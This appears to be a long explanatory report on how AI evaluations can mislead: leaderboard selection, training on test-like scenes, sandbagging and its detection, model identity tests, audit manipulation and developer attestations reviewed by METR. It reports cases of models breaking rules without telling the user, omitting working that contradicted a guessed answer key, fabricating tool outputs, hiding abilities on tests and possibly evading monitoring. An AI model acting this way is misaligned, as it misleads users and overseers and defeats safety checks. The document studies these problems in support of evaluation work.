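Real variants are rarely equally good, and picking the better one is a sensible use of testing. LMArena said that one of its purposes was to help developers find their best models. The researchers also entered two candidate versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059, a somewhat larger gap than chance alone would usually produce. When variants differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is genuine. If the true quality of the 27 variants also varied with a standard deviation of 11 points, the winner's score would be about 31 points above the average variant's true quality.

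2.0 × √(11² + 11²) ≈ 31

Half of that lead would be real, and the other half would be luck that new votes would remove. An advantage from suiting the tastes of LMArena's visitors, like that of the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, would remain after new votes, so a model can deserve its rank on the site without being better at anything else.

LMArena first replied to the paper that it published scores only for models that developers released. Willison was disappointed because this did not address developers' freedom to test dozens of variants and release the best one. In a longer reply, LMArena proposed that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. The paper recommended more than this, including a limit such as three private variants at a time and the permanent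 publication of every variant's score, which would let readers calculate for themselves how much choosing the best variant affected the result.

The same selection could make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a developer tests 10 equally capable release candidates for dangerous capabilities, and each score has a standard error of 5 points. The lowest score will be about 8 points too low on average.

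1.5 × 5 ≈ 8

The real error would probably be smaller, because all the candidates face the same questions, so an easy or hard set affects them alike. A developer could make this mistake innocently, by choosing a candidate partly for its reassuring result and then reporting that result. An evaluator could remove most of the error by running the test again on the chosen candidate. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested several versions during training and judged the model on both the release candidate and the trend across earlier versions, which also helps because it gives less weight to one lucky score.

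If a developer adjusts a model's training after each result on the same test, information about the test also reaches the model indirectly, even though the training data contains no test items. Searching that data would therefore not reveal this repeated use of one held-out test, which *BAITBENCH* lists as a form of leakage alongside copied and near-duplicate data.

### Training on scenes that look like alignment tests

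Behavioural tests usually put a model in an invented situation where misbehaving would help it reach a goal. Developers train against the same misbehaviour, often in invented situations of their own. Suppose a developer finds its model lying to an auditor at a fictional company. It writes several thousand scenes set at other fictional companies and rewards the model for telling the truth. The model could learn to be honest in general or only in scenes that seem fictional. Both earn the full reward, so the training does not favour general honesty. The developer runs the original test again, sees far fewer lies and reasonably concludes that it has fixed the problem.

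*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) is named after equipment that makes a vehicle run cleaner during emissions tests than on the road. It argues that training pressure alone can produce behaviour that detects and responds to tests, even if nobody meant to deceive anyone, much as prey animals evolve camouflage without planning to. According to the paper, this already happens, but the claim rests on a classification of six representative cases, which can't show how common such behaviour is.

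Developers try to keep training scenarios separate from tests to avoid this problem. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it aims to minimise overlap that could make its alignment assessment less reliable. It says that, except where noted, none of the evaluations in that assessment use the same tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs as training, and many cover behaviour the company doesn't directly train for. Anthropic makes a firmer claim about a test of whether hostile web pages can hijack the model, saying the model saw none of the 129 test environments in training.

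These measures rule out the closest copies, but looser resemblance is harder to avoid. The training scenes and the tests may still share a plot, such as an assistant discovering a secret in a company's files. Some overlap is also deliberate. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a document of values called a constitution, then measures how well Claude follows it. As with practice for MMLU, the learning may be real, but evaluators have to test whether it carries over to unfamiliar situations.

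Opus 5 had the best scores of any Anthropic model to date on an automated audit of conduct, and it wrote less often than Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5 that it might be in a test. If good conduct depended on recognising tests, a model that suspected them less often should have behaved worse. But Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activations found cases where it was aware of a grader without writing about it, and Anthropic said it did not know why the written suspicions had become less frequent.

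One case came from Anthropic's monitoring of its own use of Opus 5. The model's instructions forbade it to fetch web pages by typing commands, but it reasoned its way into doing so and did not tell the user. A tool that translates activations into text suggested that the model was considering how a grader would see its actions, even though it was not being trained at the time. Such translations are open to interpretation, and Anthropic detected attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. The case also shows that thinking about a grader does not always improve a model's conduct, since Opus 5 still broke the rule.

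Training gives a model plenty of reason to think about graders. Anthropic reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes and found that Opus 5 sometimes guessed what kind of problem or grader it was facing and stated an answer more confidently than its reasoning justified. In another case, the answer the model had calculated was not among the options in a multiple-choice question. The model tried to guess which option the answer key would have, then left out the working that contradicted its choice.

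Comparing models that differ in how often they suspect a test can't show whether recognising tests makes a model behave well, because the models also differ in many other ways. Comparing a single model's behaviour when it does and doesn't suspect a test can also mislead, as Apollo Research found with GPT-5.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) adds that a test can still be useful when the model suspects it is being tested. A model may become suspicious because the task is unusual, such as a high-stakes decision that people seldom give to an AI. If it would be just as suspicious of the same task in real use, the test is still representative. Suspicion is a bigger problem when it comes from something found only in the test environment, such as an implausibly empty file system. To tell the two apart, the UK AISI collects records of models doing real work and compares how suspicious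 the models are in those records and in its tests.

### Suppressed dangerous capabilities

Suppression has the opposite effect from contamination. The model keeps a dangerous ability but does not show it on tests it recognises, so it appears safer than it is. Van der Weij and colleagues gave an early demonstration in a 2024 paper, which *Lessons from a Chimp* credits with coining the term "sandbagging" for AI models. They instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information, and it did, although it answered correctly under other instructions.

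An evaluator who can read the system prompt would notice such an instruction. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) showed that underperformance is much harder to find when a developer has trained it into the model. One team built five versions of an open model from Meta. Two of them underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret password, which let the team prove that the ability was still there. The other three did not hide any ability, but some had unusual behaviors meant to attract suspicion. A second team had to identify the versions that underperformed.

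In the first round, the auditors could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activations. After 160 person-hours, they had identified one of the two sandbaggers but had also flagged all three honest models. In the second round they could also train the models, and after another 80 person-hours they found the sandbagger they had missed. They still misclassified three of the five models, one more than if they had called every model honest.

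Transcripts were little help because the sandbaggers' mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. Reasoning traces would not have exposed them either, since the builders had trained the behaviour in directly and the models did not need to plan it in writing. Probes, simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's activations, correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests. They also wrongly flagged honest models with odd habits, and the auditors struggled to know when to trust the probes.

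Training was much better at restoring the hidden ability than at identifying the sandbagging models. A single worked example from the test brought both sandbagging models back to full performance. But some models that were not sandbagging improved too, so a jump in score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Such improvements can be large. In experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, some older models that nobody had trained to fail scored no better than guessing at first, then gained 10 points or more after practice.

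These results come from one team of auditors and ten models, including five easier ones in a trial round, so they can't give a reliable detection rate. Taylor and colleagues designed the game to represent a malicious developer who wants to fool evaluators. A model that began sandbagging on its own might be easier to catch, because it would probably have to reason about when to sandbag. But it might resist attempts to restore its ability in ways that the game's models did not.

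No real developer is publicly known to have trained a model to fail tests of dangerous capability. This is only mildly reassuring, because skilled auditors with unusually deep access could not reliably tell which models had been trained to do so. Anthropic reported little sign of sandbagging in Opus 5, based on access that outsiders rarely get.

A developer could also cause hidden underperformance by mistake. Taylor and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. In the first, a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but a shallow method leaves it in place. The model then fails the test, although someone else may be able to recover the knowledge. In the second, a developer trains a model to stop refusing but corrects only open refusals, so the model might give poor answers instead. This would be a particular problem for the safeguards-off versions that developers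 prepare for outside evaluators. An evaluator could receive such a version in good faith, see no refusals and mistake the low score for the model's true ability.

In the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples from the test before measuring dangerous capabilities, whether or not anyone suspects sandbagging. This would correct both deliberate and accidental underperformance. It would also make comparisons between models fairer by reducing differences in how much each has practised for the test. The method suits tests with clear right answers, but they note that it may not be feasible for open-ended tasks, where perfect examples are hard to write. It also requires permission to train the model, which developers do not always give to external testers.

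## What evaluators can check without the developer's help

Once a model is public, outsiders can test much of it without the developer's cooperation. They can pay to use a closed model through its API like any other customer, or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published. These tests come too late to influence the release, but evaluators can choose their own tasks, budgets and dates, and publish without the developer's approval.

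### Re-testing the public model

The simplest check is to run the same tasks again after release. LMArena did this with the standard Llama 4 Maverick, and ARC Prize did it with the released o3. Both models did much worse than the versions tested earlier. Readers could check these comparisons because the earlier results were public. If an evaluator's pre-release results stay confidential, it can still compare the two versions, but readers can't check its conclusion.

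Charnock and colleagues describe three problems with testing only the public product. The product's guardrails can hide how capable the model is. Caps on how many requests a customer may send can leave an evaluator with too few results for statistical significance. And by the time an evaluator finds a dangerous capability, customers already have access to it.

On hazardous subjects, re-testing measures the model and its safeguards together, so it works best for skills that the safeguards don't affect, such as ordinary programming.

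### New tasks and old ones

Rerunning a public benchmark repeats any error that contamination caused, so evaluators write new tasks and keep them private. These tasks show how a model handles problems it has not seen, though the developer may still have trained it on similar ones. They lose some of their value with use, because testing a closed model requires sending them to the developer's servers, where the developer could keep a copy.

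An evaluator can estimate how much contamination raised a model's score by writing new items in the style of an old benchmark and comparing the model's scores on the two sets. The new items may be harder, so the evaluator also needs a model trained before the old benchmark appeared. Suppose this older model scores 50% on the old items and 46% on the new ones, while a recent model scores 80% and 66%. The new items seem to be 4 points harder, which leaves 10 points of the recent model's 14-point drop unexplained.

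(80 − 66) − (50 − 46) = 10

This assumes that the new items are harder by the same amount for both models. It also requires many items. With 200 of each kind and independent results, the 95% margin of error on the 10 points is ±13, so they could be due to chance. With 1,000 of each kind, the margin falls to about ±6.

1.96 × √((0.80 × 0.20 + 0.66 × 0.34 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.46 × 0.54) ÷ 200) ≈ 0.13

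Comparing a model's scores on old and new test questions can't detect practice on the same kind of task, because practice raises both scores. It might detect suppression. If a developer had trained a model to fail a well-known test of hazardous knowledge, the model could do better on new questions than on the old ones, unless it had learned to fail the whole subject.

### METR's tests of DeepSeek-R1

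External evaluators have the most freedom with open-weight models. They can run these models on their own computers, read the raw reasoning traces, examine the activations and train the models further. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its evaluation reports and marks three of them "No company involvement". All three cover models from DeepSeek or Qwen, two Chinese model families with published weights.

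For *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), METR tested R1, a reasoning model, on another company's servers, so DeepSeek did not choose the version, the dates or the budget. Most of the tasks came from private sets, and DeepSeek could not collect them during the test.

METR tested R1 on 76 tasks, many of them in hacking, AI research and software engineering, with up to 8 million tokens and 10 hours for each run. R1 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human expert about 35 minutes. For DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that does not reason at length before answering, the figure was about 33 minutes. On six harder AI research tasks, with 16 hours for each, R1 did about as well as a human expert at the 28th percentile. METR found no significant evidence of autonomous capabilities beyond those of existing models.

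The raw traces helped explain some of R1's failures. The model sometimes wrote that it was calling a tool, then made up the tool's output and carried on as if it were real.

METR tested R1 independently, but it may not have elicited the model's full capabilities. R1 had no built-in way to call tools, so METR asked it to write its commands as blocks of code. METR also removed the model's old reasoning from the conversation history to save space. Less than a week of such work noticeably improved R1's results on practice tasks, and METR thought more might unlock further capabilities. DeepSeek's own engineers may have known a better set-up. METR also thought extra training for multi-step work would probably help. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could do that training.

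METR did not check whether R1 was deliberately underperforming, and warned that its tests were not robust to such sandbagging. METR could have used the weights to train the model on examples from the test, as Taylor and colleagues recommend, but this takes time and skill. It also had to discard about 3% of runs because they timed out on another company's servers.

Published weights do not come with a record of the training data, the behaviour the developer rewarded or any stronger model it has kept back. Testing after release also carries more risk than with a closed model. METR published its report on 5 March 2025, about six weeks after DeepSeek released R1. If METR had found a serious danger, DeepSeek could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

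### Testing whether two models are the same

To check whether a developer released the same closed model that it provided for early testing, an evaluator can save the early model's answers to a set of prompts, send the same prompts to the released model and compare the answers. The evaluator has to collect the early answers while it still has access, and its contract has to let it keep them. OpenAI's terms, for instance, treat an unreleased model's outputs as confidential.

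The answers will not match word for word even if the model is unchanged, since a language model chooses its words partly at random. The evaluator has to test whether both sets could have come from the same distribution, meaning the same probabilities for every possible answer. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a cheap way to do this using only the text. The test takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token or character. It then calculates:

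D = W₁ + W₂ − 2B

W₁ is the average number of matches between two answers from the first set, W₂ is the same for the second set, and B is the average when one answer comes from each. If both sets come from the same model, a mixed pair should match about as often as a pair from a single set, so D should be close to zero. To see how large D could get by chance, the evaluator can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate D each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D at least as large as the original, the evaluator concludes that the distributions differ.

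The researchers first tried this test on open models with known changes. They used 25 prompts, each a Wikipedia passage for the model to continue, and collected an average of 10 answers per prompt. Some of the altered models were quantised, which means they stored their parameters less precisely to save computing power. Others carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%.

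In another experiment, closer to a developer's late training, Gao and colleagues trained a small Llama model for one pass through 1,000 examples. The test detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the prompts were still Wikipedia passages. Late training on one subject can therefore detectably change a model's answers on another.

They then applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses through which nine companies sold access to four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven served something measurably different from the weights Meta had published. Each check cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed and all of Together AI's passed. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, but the paper discloses this and says that no provider heard about the work before publication.

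By this measure, Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test doesn't show whether a company compressed the model, set it up wrongly or changed it for some other reason. An evaluator such as METR that rents an open model from another company therefore has good reason to check the host's version first. Evaluators can also use this method to detect unannounced updates to a public model by saving its answers each month and comparing them.

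The test did less well in a later paper, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), where it caught quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. With larger models, it did no better than chance if the provider sent only 20% of requests to the substitute. It could also raise false alarms, because two honest companies may run the same model on different software. When the researchers turned off random word choice and sent 100 prompts to various commercial services, the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

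A test that tolerates differences between honest providers, such as how much randomness they allow, will tend to miss small substitutions of another model. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to tell the two apart by looking at single answers. An honest provider's settings make the whole batch of answers more or less surprising for the claimed model, while a substitute writes individual answers that remain unusual for that model whatever the setting. According to the paper, rival tests that tolerate the same honest settings had no power to detect 10% substitution in 200 requests.

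Most of the newer methods do not suit closed models, because the auditor has to run the claimed model. *API-TAIL* uses that model to score each answer. The rank-based uniformity test, as described in *DiFR* (2025), compares each answer from an API with about 100 from a local copy. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) instead uses the reasoning summaries that customers can see, though a developer that changed only its summariser might appear to have changed its model.

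The probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens are stronger evidence than its text, and an evaluator with early access could save them too if the developer provides them. In March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI's API returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, but Anthropic's returned none. Several major providers had also removed or restricted a related setting after researchers used it to reconstruct a model's full probabilities. The providers had a trade secret to protect, but the change made their models harder to check.

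### From a difference in text to a difference in risk

An identity test on a closed model will often find a difference, because developers usually change something before release. A new system prompt or a habit of giving shorter answers could be enough, and neither necessarily makes the model more dangerous.

Gao and colleagues measured how well the distance between two versions' answers tracked the difference in their accuracy on a set of programming problems. Distance accounted for about 39% of the variation in that difference (R² = 0.392). In several cases the distance was large although accuracy was similar, often because both versions failed nearly every problem but in different ways. For example, one wrote plausible but incorrect code, while another wrote strings of exclamation marks.

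The opposite error, missing a change in the model, is more worrying. A model might learn to exploit one type of software flaw and still continue Wikipedia passages much as before. If an identity test detects a change, the evaluator should therefore repeat its capability tests, but detecting no change doesn't justify skipping them.

Repeating those tests properly takes many trials. Suppose the early model succeeded in 50% of hacking attempts and the released one would succeed in 60%. The evaluator would need about 390 independent trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level.

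n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4))² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 390

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The first square root measures the random variation if both versions succeed 55% of the time, and the second measures it if the rates are 50% and 60%. The 0.1 is the difference the evaluator wants to detect. Halving it to 0.05 would roughly quadruple the number of trials.

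Giving both versions the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed, because tasks that both solve or both fail add no noise to the comparison. If the released model newly solves 15% of the tasks and newly fails 5%, the evaluator needs about 155 tasks.

(1.96 × √0.20 + 0.84 × √(0.20 − 0.10²))² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 155

The reduction in tasks depends on how often the versions' results differ. If their results on each task were unrelated, they would differ half the time, and the evaluator would again need about 390 tasks. The evaluator must also have kept the early model's result on every task, because results can't be paired using only an overall score.

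Few evaluators have that many long tasks. METR ran most models at least five times on each of the 76 tasks it gave R1, or about 380 runs per model. That is enough to detect a sizeable change on those 76 tasks, but it is weaker evidence of how a model would do on new ones, because repeated runs of the same task tend to have similar results. This testing also costs far more than an identity test, which costs a dollar or less. At METR's limit of 8 million tokens per run, 390 runs could use more than 3 billion tokens, and an outsider testing without the developer's involvement has to pay for them.

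### When the developer can recognise the questions

All these checks assume that a company answers evaluators as it answers everyone else. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a company did not. According to a 2025 Reuters investigation, Meta tracked the keywords that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. It then ran the same searches and deleted the ads it found. The regulators saw fewer scam ads, although Meta had not set up a systematic filter for them. The case concerned advertising rather than a test of an AI model, but a developer can likewise log an evaluator's prompts and learn what the evaluator is looking for.

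A company that recognises the questions may need to change very few answers to pass an audit. The same paper considers a fairness audit that compares how often a model gives two groups a favourable decision. If the auditor asks about 200 people from each group and the gap between the two rates is 0.01 above the permitted limit, the company can pass by falsifying two answers.

0.01 × 200 = 2

Capability tests have the same weakness. A model that would score 55% on a 100-question test needs to get only six more questions wrong to fall below a 50% threshold.

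An evaluator can include check questions for which it already knows the model's real answers, perhaps because it asked them earlier from an ordinary customer account. If the developer can't tell which questions these are, it may falsify one of their answers and be caught. But if 20 of 400 questions are checks and the developer falsifies only two answers, the chance of catching it is about 10%.

1 − (1 − 2 ÷ 400)²⁰ ≈ 0.10

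The paper's remedy is to have the company answer a much larger set of questions without knowing which will count. The company would then have to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing, and the traps would be more likely to catch it. This requires the company's participation, as do secure hardware and cryptographic proofs.

Clever questions do not necessarily help either. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved this for a company whose model makes yes-or-no decisions about people in two groups. The auditor knows everyone's group and the type of model, and wants to measure the gap between the groups' rates of favourable decisions. After the audit, the company may switch to another model of the same type, but that model has to repeat every answer the auditor has already seen. If models of this type can produce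 any pattern of answers, then no way of choosing the questions gives a better guarantee than random sampling. The gaps that remain possible span a range of:

R = 2 − (s₁ + s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the shares of each group that the auditor asked about. If it asked about 10% of each group, R is 1.8. Before the audit, the gap could lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2, so the auditor has ruled out only a tenth of that range.

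Random questions still give a good estimate for the model that answered them, but the auditor has no guarantee about a model the developer switches to later. The theorem does not cover language models or tests of dangerous capabilities, but its assumption about flexibility fits large models well, because a developer could train one to keep its answers to a few hundred known questions and change many others.

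Auditors are in a better position if they know something the company doesn't. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) assumes the worst case, in which the company receives all the questions at once and can recognise every one, and studies how an auditor's prior knowledge can help. An evaluator of language models might compare related skills. If a model solves hard problems in ordinary chemistry but fails easy ones about toxic compounds, the cause is probably not a lack of ability. It could be ordinary refusal training, so the pattern warrants a closer look but doesn't prove manipulation.

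An evaluator can also try to avoid being recognised by using ordinary customer accounts and mixing test questions with everyday ones. But developers' terms of service commonly forbid customers to seek help with cyberattacks or to get around safeguards, and a test of hacking ability may require both. The developer can't tell an anonymous evaluator from an attacker, so it may close the account halfway through a test. Researchers who need the same account for other work therefore have a reason to avoid the riskiest questions. Developers could hardly drop these rules, since real attackers would also claim to be doing research. An evaluator can identify itself to avoid a ban, but the developer can then recognise its questions.

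### What stays out of reach

Testing public models does not cover models that a company uses only internally. METR examined such models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but only because four developers agreed to take part. Outsiders may not even know that an internal model exists unless the company announces it, as OpenAI did with its o3 preview.

Outsiders also can't reconstruct the decisions a developer made before release. They can't tell from a public model which checkpoints did badly on a safety test, which results the developer left out of its system card or what warnings its staff raised. Customers can't read a closed model's raw reasoning traces if the developer shows only summaries.

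Outside evaluators can partly measure the capabilities that a model's safeguards block, because they may find a jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute found one for GPT-5.5, but it had expert staff and was working with OpenAI. An independent evaluator would risk a ban, and the developer might fix the jailbreak before the evaluator had run enough tasks to measure anything. A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse, and the score would then still be too low. Only the developer can supply the same model with its safeguards off.

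## Developer statements and technical proof about the tested model

When evaluators can't observe a fact themselves, they can ask the developer for a formal written statement, called an attestation. The evaluators list the facts their conclusion depends on, for example that nobody trained the model to hide an ability, and the developer confirms or denies each one. The conclusion then holds only if the developer's answers are true. For a few facts, mainly which model ran during a test, cryptography or special hardware can provide proof instead.

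### What a written answer adds

Suppose a developer knows of a tool that would double its model's score on a hacking test, but doesn't mention it. If nobody asked, the developer hasn't lied and can later call the omission an oversight. But if the evaluator asked about such tools and the developer said there were none, the developer has made a false statement. A direct question also helps against honest neglect, because someone at the company has to find out the answer.

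The threat of exposure deters lying only if outsiders have a real chance of discovering the lie and the developer would suffer for it. If G is what the developer gains from a false answer, q the chance of discovery and P the penalty, a developer that cared only about money would tell the truth when:

q × P > G

If telling the truth would cost a developer $50 million in delays and a lie had a 10% chance (q) of being discovered, the penalty (P) would have to exceed $500 million to deter lying. A nonprofit evaluator has little influence over P. It can withdraw its conclusion and harm the developer's reputation, but it can't fine anyone. It has more influence over q, which it can raise by publishing the developer's answers, showing them to the developer's staff or comparing them with its own results.

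### METR's assurance checklist

METR used an "assurance checklist" in its summer 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that its capability measurements and its monitoring of the model's reasoning were not misleading. The public can't judge those answers properly because the checklist's specific wording was among the redactions Sato listed.

METR published a similar checklist in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which assessed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. METR asked Anthropic to confirm, with a brief explanation, that it had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce certain dangerous capabilities. Another item required that METR's access and information be good enough to elicit performance comparable to the best seen inside the company. METR also asked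 whether it was seeing the model's raw reasoning traces and whether Anthropic had penalised the model for writing about deception, cheating or similar misbehaviour in them.

The wording of such questions matters because a company that never looked for sandbagging can truthfully say it knows of none. In its checklist, METR therefore asked whether anyone had observed sandbagging in the model or its earlier checkpoints, and whether Anthropic had run monitoring that should have detected it. METR also asked whether Anthropic had withheld anything else that researchers would consider essential for judging how capable the model might be. Answering this catch-all question makes it harder for a developer to claim later that nobody asked the right question.

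METR wanted Anthropic's employees to be able to read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also got permission to interview staff who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the answers. One interview is a weak check, because if one in ten of the relevant staff knew that an answer was wrong, interviewing one of them at random would miss the error nine times out of ten.

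METR learned more by asking follow-up questions. Anthropic first said that it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on the model's reasoning trace. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. The first answer apparently resulted from miscommunication inside the company, so an attestation can be wrong even when nobody is lying.

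The correction affected METR's assessment. A model under such pressure might learn not to write about misaligned goals, and METR thought Anthropic had been too confident that its monitoring would reveal them. Anthropic revised parts of its report. METR still agreed that the risk was low, though it could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective training compute had grown from one model to the next, which were part of the supporting evidence. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic's answers to the checklist remain unpublished.

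### OpenAI's assertions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes a table that lists METR's key assumptions, summarizes what OpenAI told METR, and shows what METR could check for itself.

| METR's assumption | OpenAI's assertion | METR's own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not make the test results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its traces | METR found no sign of sandbagging in the traces, but called its evidence weak |
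| The model was not much better than earlier ones at sandbagging or tampering | Its capabilities fitted the growth in effective compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think its traces were harder to monitor | The model's time horizon fitted the existing trend |
| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence directly contradicting them and had shared any technique or tool known to "drastically improve performance" | METR tried other scaffolds |
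| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage safety work or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, and kept some human oversight of its security-critical work | None from outside, since this concerns internal use |
| OpenAI's models would probably stay below a 20-hour time horizon for the next six months | OpenAI shared confidential information about the assumptions behind this forecast | Several years of data on past models |

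METR did not independently verify these assertions and assumed for its assessment that they were true. If each of the five rows had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all five were right would be about 77%.

0.95^5 ≈ 0.77

One wrong answer would not necessarily have overturned METR's conclusion. For example, if the model could have reached a time horizon of 4 hours with a better tool, it would still have been far below 20 hours, which METR considered too low for the kinds of catastrophe it was assessing. A false answer about suppressed capabilities could have mattered much more, because METR used the measured time horizon as the starting point for its forecast.

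Evaluators can test some of a developer's answers. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in its own scaffold and estimated less than an hour in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, though it could not run both on exactly the same tasks. This gave METR some reason to believe it had not missed a much better set-up. No similar experiment could show how OpenAI used the model internally.

### Four companies in the Frontier Risk Report

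METR asked more companies for more information in its *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot that covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning traces. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies had approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

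The pilot assessed companies rather than single models, and METR designed it to be repeated regularly. An evaluator on such a schedule doesn't have to finish in the days before a release. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

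Part of this conclusion rested on facts that only the companies could supply. According to METR, these included details of the models' architecture and statements that the companies had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible. METR also ran its own tests, including four benchmarks measuring how well models did without written reasoning. Poor results would suggest that a model needs the reasoning trace to think, which would support the companies' account of the architecture, but they would not show that the trace accurately reflects the model's reasoning.

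METR acknowledged that a company could leave the pilot silently at any time before approving the disclosure of its non-public information. A company with worrying results could therefore have withdrawn without readers learning that it had taken part. The option to leave could affect the report even if no company used it, because an evaluator that wants a company to stay has a reason to avoid upsetting it.

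Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that several interesting supporting details were removed without any note. It also said that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced its decisions. It set a relatively high threshold for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't treat the absence of criticism of a particular company as evidence that METR found nothing to criticise.

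The companies did give up some control. They had no right to approve the public report, though METR showed them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. METR made only minor edits in that week, to correct details or add information.

METR reused the pilot's questionnaire in June 2026, when OpenAI updated its answers to the key claims for GPT-5.6 Sol. Updating old answers is quicker than writing new ones and highlights what has changed. However, some questions are hard for the developer to answer too. METR said a traditional pre-release evaluation could not show whether Sol's successors had merely learned to evade OpenAI's monitoring, because finding out requires deep, employee-like access to internal systems. If the monitoring missed a model's misbehaviour, OpenAI could sincerely attest that there was none.

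### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An evaluator can also start from the developer's argument that a model is safe and check the evidence behind it. METR did this twice for Claude Opus 4.6.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its developer's or users' intentions. METR read five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and a draft review by an internal Anthropic team. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that publishing the redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, although it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them.

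The private answers changed METR's opinion in both directions. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, and told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. A basic manual check by staff found nothing that made those environments look worse than the rest. After receiving this and other information about the scan, METR reduced its concern from significant to minor.

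Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to act covertly, but slightly more worried that the report's other experiments contained undetected errors.

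METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible", but was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It said it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. An evaluator does not have that evidence when the developer is deciding whether to release a model.

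Anthropic revised its report, and METR's second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a version from 3 March. METR now agreed, having only mostly agreed before, that Anthropic's training was relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. Its first review had objected that Anthropic's argument was mainly about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, although misalignment could also arise at other stages of training. That objection does not appear in the second review, but METR still had doubts about hidden goals. Because METR published both reviews, readers can see which criticisms Anthropic had dealt with.

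The other case concerned the risk that Opus 4.6 could dangerously speed up AI development by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none believed the model met the company's threshold, roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows that this summary left out a lot.

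The lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1%. Five of the 16 employees at first chose a higher option. Anthropic contacted those five and said afterwards that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with employees whose answers implied low risk, so this procedure can correct overestimates of risk but not underestimates.

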